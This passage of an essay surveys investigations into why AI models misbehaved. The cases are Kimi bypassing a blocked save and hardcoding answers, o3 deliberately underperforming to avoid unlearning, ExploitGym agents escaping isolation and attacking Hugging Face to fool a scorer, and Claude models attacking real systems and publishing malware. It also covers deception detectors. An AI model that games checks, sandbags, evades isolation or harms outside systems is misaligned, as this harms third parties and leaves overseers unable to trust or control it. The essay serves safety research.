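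Some of the ten cases are less convincing. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, often cheated on a programming task by writing known answers into its solution. It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was in danger of doing this. The essay concludes that the cheating was only poor judgement, but a deliberate cheat might also stop if someone kept asking about cheating. Nor can the ten cases be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour is innocent, because they were chosen for their innocent explanations.

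*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, sets up six environments in which models act in worrying ways, as practice in finding out why. The investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting, to get ideas about possible causes. They then change the prompt or the environment so that these ideas predict different results.

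In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add checks to a software library and save its work. The library already contained many errors, which blocked the save. The instructions required the model to fix them, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the block instead. Its chain of thought included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and it did. But a model that thought a big clean-up fell outside a small task would also behave this way. So the investigators asked the model, as an outside observer, what should be done in the same situation. It never recommended leaving the errors, which counts against an honest misunderstanding.

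That test assumes that a model judges a situation the same way from outside as it does while acting. In another environment, where models could cheat by reading a file containing a secret number, Kimi K2 Thinking called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own run, but never when the same run was presented as someone else's. A model's judgement from outside may therefore show what it can recognise rather than what guided it at the time.

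The investigators next asked whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut, in which case it might try to hide it. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would find it. Kimi was no more likely to choose the narrow review when it had cheated than when it had not. They treated this as weak evidence of innocence, since the model may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to hide it.

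*Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi has a real tendency to avoid effort but finds no substantial evidence that it knowingly defied the user. It also reports that when models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, only the most advanced ones do so strategically. There is no independent record of why a model acted, so the investigators rely on agreement between different experiments. As with the weighings and the optical measurements, this agreement helps only if the experiments don't share an error.

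Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. In a related investigation, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's email to investors and found that the main client used the company's product for mass surveillance. It added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered that rate by only 6 percentage points. But after the investigators removed the other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. Someone who made only the first comparison might have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

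All of this tests only explanations that somebody has thought of. Reading the chain of thought helps to identify explanations that were still in the catch-all. Without it, few people would have guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 was ignoring a suspected attack. Future models may reason less openly, which would make such explanations harder to find.

### Why o3 gave wrong answers

Suppose the company with the coding agent repeats the task and adds a note explaining what the monitoring software is for. Suppose also that a confused agent now leaves the software alone 90% of the time and a scheming one 20% of the time. If the agent leaves it alone, the probability of scheming falls from 20% to about 5%. If it deletes the software again, the probability rises to about 67%. But a careful schemer might also leave the software alone, because it could no longer claim that it didn't know what the software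 was for. If it does so 90% of the time, the test can't distinguish it from a confused agent.

Researchers encountered this problem when testing o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In the test, a model answers arithmetic questions, and a document among its files states that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment and lead to training that removes its knowledge of arithmetic. In some runs, o3 gave wrong answers on purpose. It may have been trying to secure its deployment, or it may have taken the document as a hint that the user wanted a low score. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, often interpreted the document as such a hint.

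The researchers who had studied o3 most closely found that it underperformed less as they told it more clearly to do its best. Investigators who had worked on R1 replied that this would happen whether the model was confused or seeking deployment. Clearer instructions would gradually show a confused model what the user wanted, while a model seeking deployment would give more weight to the user's wishes as the user insisted on them. If the two explanations make the decline in underperformance about equally probable, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

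A better test was to change the consequence of a high score. o3 underperformed when the consequence was losing its deployment or its knowledge, but not when it was something else. The investigators at first objected that the prompt began by saying the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so only a threat to deployment would contradict the prompt and confuse a model. The researchers then provided results from prompts without that sentence. In many of them, o3 still underperformed to avoid the threatened consequences, and it did not underperform to a statistically significant degree with the others. The investigators accepted that this answered their objection.

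One of their own results supported the explanation that o3 was looking for hints. In one version of the test, they added a record of changes to the files, showing that developers had meant to hide the 50% rule from the model, although the rule still applied. A model seeking deployment would still have a reason to do badly, but a model looking for hints would see that the rule wasn't one. o3 stopped underperforming, both in this version and after a separate set of changes that made the wording less confusing.

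One of the researchers answered that some change to the prompt will make almost any misbehaviour disappear. That would be a strong objection if the investigators had tried dozens of changes and reported the two that worked, but they had developed both for R1 and applied them to o3 without further adjustment. The changes may still have done more than remove confusion. For example, a model seeking deployment might suspect a trap when it reads about a rule it wasn't supposed to see.

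The two sides disagree less than they did at first. The researchers claim only that avoiding the consequences explains some of o3's underperformance, and the investigators withdrew a sentence saying that confusion explained all of it. Both causes may well have contributed, so the useful question is how much each did.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Investigators of real incidents can only study what the models happened to do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym when about 700 of them joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages.

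In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI studying the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

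Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, although an obvious explanation is that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The agents had discovered within hours how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, so they would have had little reason to attack anyone for the answers alone. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. Hugging Face might hold records of how the scorer had judged others, which gave agents that wanted to fool it a reason to attack. One of the main coordinators also seems to have lost interest when the attack turned up no connection to the tasks.

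Confusion about what was allowed is a less plausible explanation here than for o3. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally ready to help other agents.

That readiness could have more than one source. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and some may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. The agreed scope did not include investigating this, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The tasks also contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of them can't be solved as intended, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat.

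The investigators could not use the internal OpenAI model that about 95% of the agents ran on, so they couldn't replay the incident with a different prompt, as the investigators of Kimi and o3 had done. The inferred motive therefore rests mostly on what the agents wrote and did. Some of the records were also unreliable, because about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified in small experiments.

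Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model had run most of the other 5% of the agents. The researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript without question, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Such a bias could make hundreds of summaries agree on the same charitable reading.

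OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic was in the opposite position when it investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It could rerun the models as often as it liked, but it was judging its own products. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

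In July 2026 Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic inferred this belief from Claude's repeated statements in its chain of thought. In its later assessment, Anthropic regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, which favoured whatever justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

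The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs that the original had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

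If a sincere belief in the simulation had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made an attack less likely. Anthropic returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful course in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. This is good evidence against Anthropic's July explanation, though the signs may have changed what the model said more than what it believed.

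When a line of text stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route. That result is harder to interpret, because a model with a sincere but stubborn belief would change its mind only when the evidence was conclusive, and a reckless model might stop only when it had no excuse left.

Anthropic also found an explanation that doesn't assume the model held a particular belief or was indifferent. The model seems to have tended to continue whatever it was already doing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

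Readings of the model's internal activity added little evidence about its intentions. In 4% of its answers to follow-up questions about whether it was doing harm, a tool that describes this activity in words suggested that the model was building a justification for continuing. The company points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have described the text, and a sincere model could produce the same reading as a rationalising one.

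The other incidents looked similar from outside but seem to have had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It always abandoned the task when Anthropic offered it a way to do so without penalty soon after its assigned target had disappeared.

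Anthropic describes the weaknesses of its methods at length. Models don't write down everything that influences them, and their answers change with the phrasing of the question. An edited transcript still contains the model's earlier harmful actions, which may encourage more of them. Other language models classified most of the results. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took harmful actions about 80% of the time. Newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that they were in a simulation. Since they were in one, this doesn't show what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic has given METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

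A similar question arose about an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that the model often inferred that an AI agent, not a person, maintained a software project, because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. The investigators reject this inference because a human programmer who uses AI assistants would have the same file. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the file is little or no evidence for either explanation. The investigators also measured how often the models they tested considered real-world harm in their chain of thought before attacking, which ranged from 11% to 57% of attacks. In the remaining cases, the models may not have considered harm, or may have considered it without writing it down.

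### Detectors without undisputed cases

Researchers would like a deception detector, which would be quicker than a long investigation of each incident. It would warn them whenever a model is trying to mislead someone, perhaps by reading the model's internal activity. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has a good enough collection of deceptive and honest cases to measure how reliable these warnings would be.

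In strategic deception, a system acts in order to give someone a false belief. Many deceptive acts are simpler. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. We could find out more by seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical.

The same doubt applies to a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal information or a habit that training had rewarded, and it isn't clear whether a good detector should give a warning.

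Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, which the model may take as a request to play a dishonest character. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be answering honestly both times.

These doubts can make a detector's measured success meaningless. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the cases labelled deceptive and 5% of those labelled honest, which suggests a likelihood ratio of 18. If half of the "deceptive" cases are really role-play, the detector might be flagging all of the role-play and only 80% of the real deception. If nine tenths are role-play, it might be flagging all of the role-play and none of the real deception.

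Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could try to detect false statements rather than deceptive intent, but they would still have to know what the model believes. They could take their labels from the chain of thought, which works reasonably well for current models but may not for later ones. They could also hope that a detector trained on simple cases will work on complicated ones, though they would need some complicated cases to check this.

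Training models to deceive gives researchers more control. *AuditBench*, for example, contains 56 models with hidden behaviours that they don't admit to when asked directly. But the researchers still don't know whether a model conceals its behaviour to mislead someone or has merely learned to deny it.

Real incidents are not artificial in the way these tests are, but somebody has to decide which of them involved deception. That is the job of model forensics, but its error rates are unknown, and a detector trained on its conclusions would also learn its mistakes.

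*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a way to measure those error rates. Researchers would make two models that take the same harmful action, one deliberately and the other by mistake, and see whether investigators can tell them apart. In a rough version, one model had the job of repaying a friend and a secret instruction to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. For the innocent counterpart, the researchers took a model that had simply repaid the friend and edited its records so that the wrong address appeared throughout, which made it seem to have paid the wrong person too. With enough such pairs, researchers could count how often investigators accuse the innocent model and how often they clear the guilty one, at least for motives that someone has planted.
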